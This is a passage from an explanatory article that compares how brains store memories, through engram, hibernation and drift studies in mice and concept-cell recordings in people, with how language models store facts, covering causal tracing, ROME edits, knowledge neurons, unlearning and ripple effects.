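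| When the tagged cells were active | Mice in firing test | Did firing them cause freezing in a neutral box? | Mice in silencing test | Did silencing them reduce freezing in the training box? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shock | 12 | No | 12 | No |
| During the shock | 8 | Yes | 4 | Yes |
| While the mouse froze | 14 | Yes | 6 | Yes |
| Between bouts of freezing | 8 | No | 7 | No |

The number of tagged cells did not explain the difference. The cells also did not simply trigger pain or freezing. A mouse that receives a shock the moment it enters a box doesn't learn to fear the box, and firing its shock cells the next day had no effect. Mice also freeze by instinct when something sweeps overhead, and firing the cells active during that freezing had no effect either. The silencing test is the weaker half of the evidence because it used four "shock" mice and six "freezing" mice.

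The cells active before the shock don't become part of the trace, even though the mouse gets to know the box during those minutes. When Pouget and colleagues silenced activity in CA1 during that time, the mice remembered poorly the next day, so the mouse needs this activity to learn. A cell's role in forming a memory is therefore not good evidence that the cell holds the memory later.

Pouget and colleagues also recorded CA1 activity in nine mice without stimulating the cells. During learning, the four groups of cells overlapped by only about 1% on average. During normal recall a day later, no group was more active than the others. The only difference they found was that "freezing" cells still tended to fire together and cells in the other groups did not. Looking for the most active cells during recall would therefore have missed the cells identified in the light experiments. Probes and interventions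 give similarly conflicting results in artificial networks.

### Memories that survived the loss of half the synapses

If a memory consists of strengthened synapses, destroying a large share of the synapses should damage it. Live Science's *Memory may not work how we thought* reports that hibernating marmots and ground squirrels lose many connections between neurons, yet according to some studies they still recognize companions and remember where food is.

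Researchers can put mice into a similar state. *A discrete neuronal circuit induces a hibernation-like state in rodents* (2020) identified a circuit in the hypothalamus that, when active, lowers body temperature and oxygen use for long periods. Lin, Takahashi-Nakazato and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Artificial hibernation reveals synaptic engram architecture associated with memory retention*. Their mice learned to fear a box and to find sugar pellets in a plus-shaped maze, then spent 48 hours in artificial hibernation.

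During artificial hibernation, firing in the mouse hippocampus fell by about 70%. Synapses began to disappear within 30 minutes, and more than half were gone within 24 hours. *Artificial hibernation reveals secrets of long-term memory* (2026), from WPI-IIIS, the institute of one of the collaborating teams, reports that size made no difference to which synapses were lost. This conflicts with the standard account, in which synapses on large dendritic spines, the small bumps that receive signals, should have survived because spines grow when synapses strengthen. After the mice woke, many spines grew back in the same places.

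The mice remembered both tasks as well as mice that had not hibernated, and did better on some measures. Both tasks depend on the hippocampus, because damaging it after training abolished the memories in a control experiment described in *Putting mice into hibernation causes a major loss of synapses* (2026). Place cells, which fire when a mouse is in a particular spot, still fired in the same spots after hibernation. A decoder could work out the mouse's position from the activity of many cells as accurately as before.

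To find out what had survived, Lin and colleagues put fluorescent labels on synapses between cells thought to belong to a memory, then found the same synapses under an electron microscope. Multi-synaptic boutons, in which a single sending terminal contacts several receiving spines, had been more likely to last, as had clusters of labelled synapses on the receiving cell.

The team put other mice under long anaesthesia and gave them a drug that stops synapses from strengthening. These mice also lost many synapses, but their clusters were disrupted too, and their memories did not survive. This is the best evidence that the clusters matter, but it is not decisive, because the two groups also differed in anaesthetic and drug. Lin told the biotechnology magazine GEN that the team had found a correlation but had not proved a causal link. A direct test would break up the clusters in hibernating mice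 and leave other synapses alone, and the team hopes to do something similar.

Redundancy might also explain some of the survival. Suppose that a memory drives each of many cells through 1,000 equally strong synapses, and that each synapse has an even chance of disappearing. Each cell keeps about 500, and chance makes that number vary by only about 3% between cells. Every cell then receives about half its former input, so the pattern across cells hardly changes, and a general increase in excitability could make up for the loss. The anaesthesia result counts against this as a full explanation, unless the drug itself did the damage. It is also unclear how much of the memory was usable when the synapses were at their lowest, because a hibernating mouse can't be tested in a maze. The mice may have relied partly on connections that had regrown by the time of the test.

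These results do not contradict those of Cardozo and colleagues, who measured synapses in the amygdala, while Lin and colleagues measured losses in the hippocampus. Kazumasa Tanaka, the senior researcher on the hibernation study, told Live Science that it is not evidence against the idea that strengthening synapses forms memories. Tanaka suggests that keeping a memory may depend on something else.

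### The cells change while the memory persists

The cells that respond to a familiar situation change from day to day, even when a mouse learns nothing new. Neuroscientists call this representational drift. In *Long-term dynamics of CA1 hippocampal place codes*, Ziv, Burns and colleagues (2013) followed thousands of hippocampal cells over several weeks as mice ran along a familiar track. Any two days had only 15 to 25% of their active place cells in common. But the shared cells kept their preferred spots, so a mouse's location could still be worked out from its brain activity weeks later.

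A memory could outlast drift if a minority of cells stays stable, or if the cells that receive the signals keep adjusting to the changes. In the rotated two-neuron code for keys and milk, for example, a receiving cell that still responded only to the first neuron would get a mixture of "keys" and "milk", and would have to start combining signals from both neurons to recover "keys". Some apparent drift may also arise because a mouse runs differently on different days or because software fails to match a cell with its earlier image.

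The synapses involved may also differ between learning and recall. Gobbo, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct spatial distribution of potentiated dendritic spines*, labelled spines in CA1 that had probably strengthened during fear learning. In cells active during learning, these spines were more common in two outer layers, whose inputs differ from those of the layer between them. In cells active during recall a day later, they were more common in that middle layer. Each group had only two to four mice, so this finding is tentative.

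Over longer periods, a memory can come to depend on a different part of the brain. According to Stanford Neurosciences Institute's *Brain connections last as long as the memories they store*, a mouse loses a new memory if surgery disrupts its hippocampus within about a month, but keeps it if the surgery comes later, because by then the memory relies on the neocortex. West describes mature memories of facts and events as spread diffusely through the cortex, where local damage does not easily erase them. A claim about where a brain keeps a memory therefore needs to include a time, since it could be true at first and mostly false a month later. Claims about where a language model stores something don't go out of date this way between training runs.

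### Strengths or wiring

In the older model of memory, the brain stores information in the strengths of synapses, while in a rival model it stores information in the pattern of which cells connect to which. Either method could store a great deal. A cell that can connect to any 100 of 1,000 neighbours has about 10¹⁴⁰ possible sets of partners, even if every connection is equally strong. A cell with 100 fixed partners and 25 distinguishable strengths for each connection has about as many possible combinations of strengths.

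The main support for the wiring model comes from experiments on amnesia by Susumu Tonegawa's group. They taught mice to fear a cage and then gave them a drug that prevents synapses from strengthening. The mice seemed to forget, but The Scientist reported that the fear returned when the experimenters used light to fire the cells that had been active during learning. Tonegawa concluded that the mice still had the memories but had lost access to them. According to a later account in SciTechDaily, the group proposed that the pattern of connections formed in the first few minutes is enough to store a memory, without lasting strengthening.

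This shows that some trace survives the drug, but not that the trace is a complete memory. The light makes all the tagged cells fire together, which partly substitutes for a cue. The surviving connections might be able to carry a strong artificial signal but be too weak for the mouse to use without the light.

Work at South Korea's Institute for Basic Science suggests that new connections preserve something of a memory, and that their strength affects whether an ordinary reminder can bring it back. The Asia Business Daily's *IBS Identifies Synaptic Strengthening Between Engram Cells* reports that learning increased both the number and the size of synapses between engram cells. Blocking protein production a single time reduced the growth in size but left some of the extra synapses. Natural recall became weak, but artificial recall remained possible.

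In the simplest version of the wiring model, the cells of one memory wire themselves to each other. Kwon describes an experiment in which the connections between such cells were larger and denser. But in *Synaptic architecture of a memory engram in the mouse hippocampus*, Uytiepo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) reconstructed part of the hippocampal wiring in three dimensions after learning and found no strong preference for such connections. Cells that had been active during learning had instead expanded their connections through multi-synaptic boutons, whether or not the receiving cells had been active too. If they are right, a map of a memory's connections will include many links to cells that played no part in the learning. Lin and colleagues later found that multi-synaptic boutons tend to survive hibernation.

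### Is the engram the wrong thing to look for?

Drift and hibernation both challenge the idea that an engram is a fixed object in the brain. Mace, O'Sullivan and Wilson (2026), in *Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience*, argue that the field relies too heavily on experiments at the level of cells and molecules, and warn that it may become "data-rich but understanding-poor". They defend methodological reductionism, the practice of intervening on small parts to learn about causes, but reject explanatory reductionism, the view that a description of the small parts would by itself fully explain memory.

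Mace and colleagues compare a neuron to a drummer who plays in both a rock band and a jazz quartet. Both groups are real and neither is part of the other, though they share a member. One neuron can likewise belong to several circuits, so a list of neurons isn't enough to identify which circuit is at work. The researchers suggest thinking of an engram as a causal motif, a pattern of cause and effect that different physical parts can carry out at different times.

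A reductionist can answer that the methods under attack have produced most of what is known about engrams. The philosopher John Bickle, whom Mace and colleagues cite as a defender of the stronger view, seeks to explain behaviour through cellular and molecular processes alone. Mace and colleagues reply that researchers running tagging experiments knew where to look only because earlier psychology and research on whole brain systems had pointed to the hippocampus. The hibernation study gives each side some support. Lin and colleagues used extremely fine-grained methods, but they found an arrangement of synapses, which nobody could have seen by studying synapses one at a time.

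The proposal also has a weakness. If different cells can carry the same motif on different days, researchers need evidence that it is the same motif besides the fact that the mouse still remembers. Otherwise "the engram survived" means only that the memory survived. A good linking description would provide this evidence by specifying which pattern has to stay the same and predicting which losses of cells or synapses the memory can tolerate.

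### People learning associations and concepts

Nobody can tag and silence a healthy person's memory cells, so most human evidence comes from recording. Doctors implant electrodes in the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus, to find the source of some epilepsy patients' seizures. Recordings from these patients have revealed concept cells, which respond to a particular person or place in very different photographs and sometimes to the written name. There must be many such cells for each familiar concept, because researchers find them fairly regularly. If only one cell in a million responded to Clint Eastwood, electrodes that recorded 100 cells would have about a one in ten thousand chance of finding it.

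Ison, Quian Quiroga and Fried (2015), in *Rapid Encoding of New Memories by Individual Neurons in the Human Brain*, recorded such cells while 14 patients learned pairs of a person and a place, such as Clint Eastwood and the Leaning Tower of Pisa. Within a few trials, a large proportion of the cells that had at first responded to only one picture of a pair also began to respond to the other, but not to pictures from other pairs.

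These recordings are about as close as anyone has come to watching a single human neuron take part in learning something like a fact. But the new response shows an association rather than a proposition, since it doesn't distinguish "Eastwood visited the tower" from "Eastwood painted the tower". The recordings also don't show that the memory depends on the cell, or that the cell's own synapses changed, since it may have received a new signal from elsewhere.

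In *Hippocampal neurons code individual episodic memories in humans*, Kolibius, Roux and colleagues (2023) recorded from 30 people and found that some hippocampal neurons responded instead to a particular combination of elements from a learned episode, and not to any one element wherever it appeared. The two findings suggest different ways to store the news about the car keys, and a brain could use both. The first is to link cells for keys with cells for the refrigerator, and the second is to have separate cells stand for the combination.

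Brain scanning covers far more of the brain but in much less detail. Each point in a functional MRI image shows changes in blood oxygen in a region containing a very large number of neurons. In *Monitoring the growth of the neural representations of new animal concepts*, Bauer and Just (2015) taught volunteers where eight extinct animals lived and what they ate, one property at a time. After each lesson, information about the new property appeared in the activity of brain regions already associated with that kind of property. Information about the first property remained after volunteers learned the second. A classifier could also identify which of the eight animals a person was thinking about.

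That result lets us describe in words some of what a person has just learned and, in part, where in the brain it shows up. However, the classifier had been trained on scans labeled with the animals' names, and it chose from a list of eight, so it could not have detected on its own that someone had learned about an extinct animal. It also relied on brain activity recorded while people thought about the animals, not on whatever stores the knowledge when they are thinking about something else.

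In *Fast track to the neocortex* (2018), Brodt, Gais and colleagues looked for the lasting change in the brains of volunteers who had learned where objects were. They used a type of MRI that measures how water moves through tissue, which gives a rough indication of the tissue's fine structure. About an hour after learning, they found changes in the posterior parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, in areas that were also active during the memory task. The changes were still there at 12 hours. This is evidence of a physical trace in people, but the method can't show which cells or synapses changed, or separate the trace of one object's location from another's.

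### Reading a memory from wiring alone

None of these experiments recovered the content of a memory from brain structure. Uytiepo and colleagues and Lin and colleagues knew what their mice had learned, and they used labels to find the relevant cells or synapses. They discovered what kind of structure goes with having a memory. Someone with only the wiring diagrams would not have been able to tell from this work which box the mice feared.

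In a proper test, researchers would train ten mice to find food, each in one of the four arms of a maze. Analysts who knew the maze but not which arm each mouse had learned would then try to identify the arm from a map of the mouse's brain. Their chance of guessing all ten correctly would be about one in a million. Nobody seems to have passed a test like this for a learned memory in a mammal.

Researchers can already predict some functions from wiring. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) describes an artificial network built with the measured connections of part of the fruit fly's brain. After the researchers trained it to detect motion, its units behaved much like the real neurons. But this circuit is nearly the same in every fly, so researchers can combine its wiring with decades of recordings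 from other flies, whereas what an individual mouse has learned is specific to that mouse. The fly researchers also had to specify the task the network should perform, because the wiring diagram left many properties of the cells and synapses unknown.

Neuroscientists disagree on whether memories could be read from a static map of a brain, even in principle. In *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists. About 70% agreed that long-term memories rest mainly on the connections between neurons and the strengths of those connections. But the respondents' typical estimate of the chance that anyone could extract a memory from such a map was about 40%, and they did not agree on how detailed the map would need to be.

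### From a mouse's fear to a person's knowledge

The closest animal parallel to Henry's nap is an experiment by Abdou, Shehata and colleagues (2018), reported in *Synapse-specific representation of the identity of overlapping memory engrams*. They taught mice to fear two different tones, and the two memories shared many cells. When the researchers weakened the synapses specific to the memory of one tone, the mice lost their fear of that tone but still feared the other. So memories can share cells in a brain and still be separable at the synapses, much like the keys and the umbrella in the four-weight layer. The argument of Ramsey and colleagues about distributed networks therefore doesn't automatically apply to brains in which memories overlap.

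A mouse's fear of a tone is very different from a person's knowledge that the car keys are in the refrigerator. The experimenters measure the fear mostly by freezing, and a mouse that freezes when light fires its tagged cells may be remembering the box or may just be afraid. A person who knows where the keys are can say so, walk to the kitchen, infer that the keys are cold and correct somebody who says they are in the drawer. To show that a set of synapses carries this knowledge, an experimenter would have to disable them and find that the person had lost all of these abilities but still knew where the milk was. The mouse experiments give some reason to expect that such a set could exist for a recent memory, because mice and people have similar hippocampal circuits. The experiments give much less reason to expect it for something a person has known for years, which probably depends on the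 cortex and may be closely connected with much other knowledge.

A person who learns that the keys are in the refrigerator already has concepts of keys and refrigerators. If the cells that Ison and colleagues recorded are typical, much of the change may consist of new links between existing groups of cells. Someone looking for the fact should then expect to find altered connections between the cells for keys and the cells for refrigerators, rather than a "keys in the refrigerator" cell or a separate patch of tissue. Many of the cells for keys and refrigerators also take part in what the person knows about car journeys and cold milk.

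## Where a language model stores a fact

Researchers can change part of a language model, ask it the same question again and then undo the change as often as they like, which nobody can do with a synapse in a person's brain. They have done this mostly with short facts, such as that the capital of France is Paris. In 2022 one group identified what looked like the place where a model stores such facts, and rewrote individual facts there. Later experiments confirmed that the rewriting works but weakened most of the reasons for thinking that the facts are stored there.

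### How "France" leads to "Paris"

To complete "The capital of France is", a model has to bring together the subject (France) and the relation (capital of). It has to do this at the last word, "is", because that is where it predicts the next one. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied how GPT-2 XL and GPT-J do it, using about 1,200 facts for each model. They disabled parts of the computation, watched what happened to the answer, and arrived at an account with three steps:

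1. In the early layers, feed-forward blocks add information about France to the vector at the word "France".
2. Attention carries information about the relation to the last word.
3. In later layers, attention heads at the last word use the relation to pick the answer out of the enriched vector for France.

To see what a vector contained partway through the model, the researchers applied the model's final output step to it early, which ranks words. For "Iron Man", the top words included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". In the later layers, nearly half of the top 50 words for a typical subject also appeared in Wikipedia passages about it. Disabling ten early feed-forward blocks in a row lowered that share by about 88%, while disabling attention over ten layers lowered it by less than 30%.

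They tested the other two steps by stopping information in earlier words from reaching the last word. Blocking information from the relation lowered the probability of the right answer by 35 to 45%, and blocking information from the subject, in somewhat later layers, lowered it by up to 60%.

The extraction step does more than copy, because attention moves to first place an answer that ranked, on average, only about 1,000th among the words the subject's vector favoured. This happened for about 68% of the facts in GPT-2 XL, so the account leaves out many cases. In 30% of these extractions (39% in GPT-J), the weights of some attention head already linked the subject to the answer, so even on this account, feed-forward blocks do not hold everything the model has learned about France.

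### Causal tracing

A year earlier, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, had asked which activations matter most when a model recalls a fact. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times. One of their examples is the Space Needle, a tower in Seattle:

1. In the clean run, the model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the experimenters record all its activations.
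2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" before the first layer, so that the model usually gets the answer wrong.
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but put back one clean activation, at one word and one layer.

The effect of that activation is the probability of "Seattle" in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. If restoring a single activation brings back the right answer, that activation must carry much of the information the noise destroyed.

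Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that position, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. Researchers who trace feed-forward blocks usually restore several neighbouring layers at once, so these results locate the fact less precisely than they appear to.

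Meng and colleagues proposed that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes the end of the subject's name, and that attention later copies the result to the last word of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of these middle blocks could store any fact equally well. But causal tracing manipulates activations, and a fact that lasts between conversations has to be in the weights, so they tried to change a fact by changing the weights of one block.

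### Rewriting one fact

A feed-forward block multiplies its input by one weight matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix, W. Meng and colleagues treat W as a memory for looking things up. The vector that goes into it is called a key and the vector that comes out is called a value. (These keys have nothing to do with the ones in the refrigerator.) Their method, Rank-One Model Editing or ROME, changes only W:

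new W = W + Λ(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ

Suppose that someone wants the model to answer that the capital of France is Lyon. The symbols then mean the following:

- k∗ is the key for France: the activations that enter W at the end of the word "France", averaged over a set of short random openings.
- v∗ is the value that would make the model answer "Lyon". A search finds it by adjusting the block's output until "Lyon" becomes likely, while keeping the model's continuations of "France is a" nearly the same.
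- C records which directions keys commonly take. If the columns of a matrix K are keys collected from Wikipedia text, C is K times its transpose.
- Λ is the missing part of the output, v∗ − Wk∗, divided by the number (C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk∗. The division makes the new matrix turn k∗ into exactly v∗.
- The raised T turns a column of numbers into a row. A column times a row is a full matrix.

Of all the matrices that turn k∗ into v∗, this is the one that least disturbs the outputs for the Wikipedia keys.

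The arithmetic is easy to follow with keys and values of two numbers each. Let C be the identity matrix, which means that the sampled keys favour no direction. The key is (1, 1), and the output for it must change by (−2, 2). Then (C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk∗ is 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2, so Λ is (−1, 1), and the update is the matrix with rows (−1, −1) and (1, 1). Different keys receive different amounts of the change:

| Key | Change in output | Share of the intended change |
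|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (−2, 2) | all |
| (1, 0) | (−1, 1) | half |
| (0, 1) | (−1, 1) | half |
| (1, −1) | (0, 0) | none |

As in the car-keys layer, every weight changed in the original coordinates, yet the update only takes the dot product of a key with (1, 1) and adds that multiple of (−1, 1) to the output. If we describe inputs and outputs by how far they point along (1, 1) and (1, −1), using directions of length 1, the update has a single nonzero entry, −2.

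The same holds at full size in GPT-2 XL, where W has 1,600 × 6,400 weights, or about 10 million. A ROME edit can change all of them, but two lists with 8,000 numbers in total describe the whole edit. Every row of the update is a multiple of the same vector, and *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows how this regularity can reveal which layer someone has edited.

### Why overlapping keys cause side effects

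The key (1, 0) might belong to another country whose capital nobody meant to change, but it overlaps with (1, 1), so the edit changes its output too. Editors can't avoid this entirely, but they can choose which keys it affects most. Suppose the Wikipedia sample has many keys along the first coordinate, so that C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The update then has rows (−0.4, −1.6) and (0.4, 1.6). The key (1, 1) still receives the full change, but (1, 0) receives a fifth of it, and the rarer key (0, 1) receives four fifths. The output for (1, −1), which the first version did not change, now changes by (1.2, −1.2).

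A later method, AlphaEdit, tries to protect a chosen set of keys completely. In the example, the update with rows (0, −2) and (0, 2) leaves (1, 0) untouched and still gives (1, 1) the full change, but (0, 1) now receives the full change as well. With only two dimensions, no other update both protects (1, 0) and gives (1, 1) the full change. A real block has thousands of dimensions, so an editor can protect many keys, as long as the key for the edited fact is not a combination of them.

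Facts about the same subject are harder to edit separately. ROME computes k∗ from the subject alone, so "The capital of France is" and "The official language of France is" use nearly the same key. The edit therefore changes the block's output in both cases, and v∗ must lead later layers to a new capital but the old language. The search for v∗ includes only one check for this, which uses the phrase "France is a".

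Meng and colleagues tested ROME on thousands of false statements, editing one fact at a time. After an edit, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in essentially every case when the wording was the same, and in 96% of cases when it was different. The gap between the two probabilities was 98 percentage points in the original wording and 63 in paraphrases. The researchers also tested the same question on similar subjects for which the old answer was right. There, the right answer had the higher probability 78% of the time before editing and 75% after editing with ROME. After ordinary training on the new statement, restricted to one layer, the figure was 40%.

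Those good results establish editable localization for this set of questions, since changing one matrix is enough to replace an answer without much damage to the answers about other subjects with the same relation. But this score covers only those subjects, so it doesn't measure whether the edit changed other things the model has learned about France.

### The best layer to trace and the best layer to edit

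If causal tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work best where tracing finds the strongest effect. Meng and colleagues found that, averaged over many facts, tracing effects and edit success both peaked in the middle layers. Hase and colleagues found no such match when they compared individual facts in GPT-J. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits that model, edits were if anything slightly less successful for facts with stronger tracing effects (a correlation of −0.13).

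Edits succeeded in nearly every layer, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues got the same result when they scored the edits on paraphrases and neighbouring subjects. They also tested other tasks, including erasing a fact by making the true answer as unlikely as possible. Across all the tasks and four editing methods, tracing never explained more than 3.2% of the variation beyond what the choice of layer explained, even for erasure, where knowing a fact's location should help most.

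Their explanation is that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." This fits the conjecture that the middle layers are interchangeable, so the result weakens the case for using tracing to guide editing more than it weakens Meng and colleagues' picture of feed-forward memory. An edit in one layer can also override what other layers contribute, so a successful edit is poor evidence of where the original fact was stored.

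### Neurons for facts and neurons for grammar

In 2022 Dai and colleagues looked for something smaller than a layer and proposed that a handful of "knowledge neurons" in the feed-forward blocks hold each fact. To score a neuron, they gradually raised its activation from zero to its normal value and added up how much this increased the probability of the right answer. They kept the neurons that scored highly across many wordings of a fact. They adjusted the threshold until two to five neurons remained, so the small number is partly a result of the method.

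Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same search to grammar. In the model BERT they found one neuron for the singular words "this" and "that" and another for the plurals "these" and "those". These neurons were as localized as the ones for facts and lay in the same upper layers. Silencing them changed the probabilities of singular and plural words but overturned at most 5.2% of the model's choices between the two. It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which appears more often with plural nouns but also goes with singular ones ("scattered rioting"). For facts, they cite tests in which changing the knowledge neurons produced the intended answer between 2% and 48% of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

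Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward blocks store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge. The grammar result alone does not establish that, because a network could store facts and grammar in the same kind of place. The weak effects are a bigger problem for the idea that a single neuron stores a fact. If silencing a neuron rarely changes the answer, the neuron may contribute to the fact, but it can't be the only thing that stores it.

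The knowledge-neuron view also predicts that different wordings of a fact will lead to the same neurons. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, tested this with three search methods, measuring what share of the neurons found for a fact turned up for more than one wording. In LLaMA3-8b, all three methods classed 77% of facts as inconsistent, and for those facts the share was about 3%. Even for the facts classed as consistent, the share was below 20%. Chen, Cao and Chen (2024) had already reported that different neurons can store the same fact. *Knowledge Localization* proposes that neurons are associated with questions more than with facts, and that attention selects the neurons that suit the question.

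Some of the mismatch may come from errors in the search methods. Some may also arise because a model has to process "France's capital is" and "The city that serves as the capital of France is" differently, even if it stores the fact only once. Similarly, a reader's eyes move differently over the two sentences, but this doesn't mean the reader has two beliefs about Paris.

### Several layers and more than one route

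The most detailed recent evidence comes from Hochman and colleagues, who found that recalling a fact takes several layers and that most facts have a backup route. They used pairs of prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" and "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is". They first froze the vectors for "Angela Merkel" after a given layer, so that later layers could use them but not change them, and looked for the earliest layer at which they could do this and still get the answer "German". On average this was between layers 4 and 5 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, and around layer 8 of 36 in Qwen3 8B. They then skipped as many of the earlier layers as they could, filling the gaps with activations from the Bill Gates prompt.

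The shortest routes the researchers found skipped at least one layer for 33% of facts in Llama and 79% in Qwen. The backup routes were longer and ended much deeper, at about layer 14 in Llama and 18 in Qwen. For about a third of the prompts, the researchers could join the start of the main route to the end of the backup route and still get the right answer.

There was also no single point at which the finished fact passed to the rest of the model. When the experimenters gave the later layers only the final vectors of a main route, and took everything before that from the Bill Gates prompt, Llama failed on 45% of facts and Qwen on 56%, because attention had also been passing information from earlier stages directly to later words. The final vectors were still almost always necessary, since overwriting them destroyed the answer more than 99% of the time.

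Hochman and colleagues infer that the model stores each fact across several layers, which goes a little beyond what the experiment shows. A layer may be necessary because its weights hold part of the fact or because it puts the name into a form that a later layer can use, and the experiment can't distinguish the two. The depth of the backup routes also depended on the method. When the experimenters filled the gaps with earlier vectors from the same prompt instead, Llama's backup routes ended at about layer 18.

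*Knowledge Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) contrasts the hypothesis that separate regions of a model encode knowledge with the hypothesis that the connections between regions do. Most of the evidence since then favours connections, but regions still differ in what they contribute. Early feed-forward blocks contribute much more than early attention to what a model retrieves about a subject, even if no single block holds a whole fact.

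### How one block can hold many facts

Theorists have meanwhile worked out how overlapping storage can be reliable. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, start from the simplest memory of this kind, a matrix that is a sum of one value-times-key product for each fact. When the key for France comes in, the output has two parts:

output = (value for France) × (overlap of France's key with itself) + sum over all other facts of (their value) × (overlap of their key with France's)

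The first part is the signal and the second is cross-talk. The memory works as long as the right answer still scores higher than every other answer once the cross-talk is included. In a transformer it needs to win by a clear margin, because attention delivers a slightly inaccurate key. For keys and values that point in random directions, Garcia and colleagues prove that the worst margin in a feed-forward block they construct is at least

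1 − c√(F log F / (md))

where F is the number of facts, m the number of neurons in the block, d the length of the vectors that enter it, and c a constant. Each added fact brings a little more cross-talk for all the others, and a wider block can tolerate more of it. Keys that cluster together, as they do in real models, make the margin smaller. An earlier paper, *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025), found a trade-off between how many facts such a block can hold and how well a transformer can use them.

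The nonlinear step between the two matrices can reduce cross-talk. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* describes it as a filter that lets a strong "Golden Gate Bridge" signal through and blocks weak, accidental ones. So real blocks can keep facts apart better than the two-number example suggests.

Garcia and colleagues also prove that any feed-forward block is exactly equivalent to a memory of this form, after a correction for how its neurons' activations vary together. For any new input, the block's output is a weighted sum of its outputs for a list of stored examples, weighted by how similar the new input is to each one. The proof works for any list of examples that is varied enough, including inputs that never occurred in training, so one block has endlessly many such decompositions. Although the stored examples resemble the separate parts that Ramsey and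 colleagues could not find in Network A, the theorem does not single out one list as what the block has learned. To do that, researchers would have to show that one decomposition predicts the results of interventions better than the others.

### Can anyone erase one fact?

A fact is separable in the sense that matters for Henry and his car keys if someone can remove it and leave the rest intact. Chen and colleagues made the most direct attempt at this among these experiments. They set the weights of a fact's knowledge neurons to zero in LLaMA3-8b, once using the neurons for a single wording of the fact and once using those for all the wordings they had. The first three scores in the table run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The last column shows the rise in perplexity, which measures how much worse the model became at predicting ordinary text.

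| Kind of fact | Neurons removed | Erased in the original wording | Erased in other wordings | Unrelated answers kept | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | for one wording | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 4% |
| Consistent | for all wordings | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 18% |
| Inconsistent | for one wording | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 5% |
| Inconsistent | for all wordings | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 105% |

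For the inconsistent facts, which are the large majority, removing a few neurons left the fact almost intact in other wordings. Removing all of them erased the fact less than half the time and seriously damaged everything else. The method clearly failed, but it is crude, because setting a neuron's weights to zero also removes whatever else that neuron does. A ROME edit instead changes a direction and can leave keys at right angles to it unaffected.

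ROME scores much better, but it replaces facts rather than erasing them. After the edit, one block pushes towards "Lyon" strongly enough to outweigh whatever the other layers and attention heads still contribute towards "Paris". The old fact may still be in the weights, and a wording that avoids the edited key can bring it back. When Niu and colleagues used ROME to make GPT-2 XL recommend a lawyer for a toothache, the model still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain".

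The damage also adds up over many edits. In small-scale experiments by Garcia and colleagues, the best earlier editing methods' scores fell to about 30% when they had to change a tenth of a model's facts. Replacing the entire feed-forward block with a newly built one gave nearly perfect results. This shows that a block can be replaced as a unit, but the method depends on the block being there to store a known list of facts. Nobody has such a list for a commercial language model, where the same block also helps with grammar and much else.

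Unlearning methods aim to actually remove material from a model, usually a whole body of text rather than one fact. They typically train the model further, both to make the unwanted answers less likely and to preserve everything else. Under the standard set by the TOFU benchmark, the model should end up behaving as if it had never seen the material. The methods in the benchmark's original comparison did not meet that standard. Even in experiments where researchers knew which weights held the material, limiting the unlearning to those weights did not always give a better balance between forgetting the material and keeping the rest.

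Anyone who has just inserted a fact into a model with ROME can erase it perfectly by subtracting the matrix that ROME added, Λ(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ, which restores every weight to its earlier value. This works even if the fact shares those weights with other facts. Nobody has such a matrix for a fact learned in ordinary training, and one may not exist. A model learns that Paris is the capital of France from a huge number of sentences, most of which also teach it something else.

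## How one new fact affects the rest of what is known

Suppose a language model used to answer that the car keys are in the coat, and a little more training makes it answer that they are in the refrigerator. The obvious description of the change is "It learned that the keys are in the refrigerator." To find out whether that sentence covers the whole change, someone would have to compare the model's answers to many other questions before and after the training. Some of those answers should change too, because the keys are no longer in the coat and are probably cold. Others may change for no good reason, such as if the model now answers that the umbrella is in the refrigerator as well. The model may also get questions wrong that it used to get right, such as where the house keys hang.

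If the answers about the umbrella or the house keys have changed, the sentence leaves out part of what the update did. Even when updates are perfect, the same sentence can describe two that change different answers, because which answers should change depends on what else the model knows. A model should now answer that the keys are at the office if it knows the refrigerator is there, but not otherwise.

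### Consequences that should follow

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, use "ripple effects" to mean the further changes that a new fact requires. In one of their examples, an edit gives the singer Prince an extra sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The model should then also answer that Prince is Carminowe's sibling, and include Carminowe's profession when asked what Prince's siblings do. It should give the new answer when asked about the siblings of "Prince Roger Nelson" or "the founder of Paisley Park Records". But it should still list Tyka Nelson as a sibling and name the same mother. Cohen and colleagues built about 5,000 edits with tests of this kind. The editing methods they tried usually changed the edited fact but often missed its consequences. Putting the new fact in the prompt worked better.

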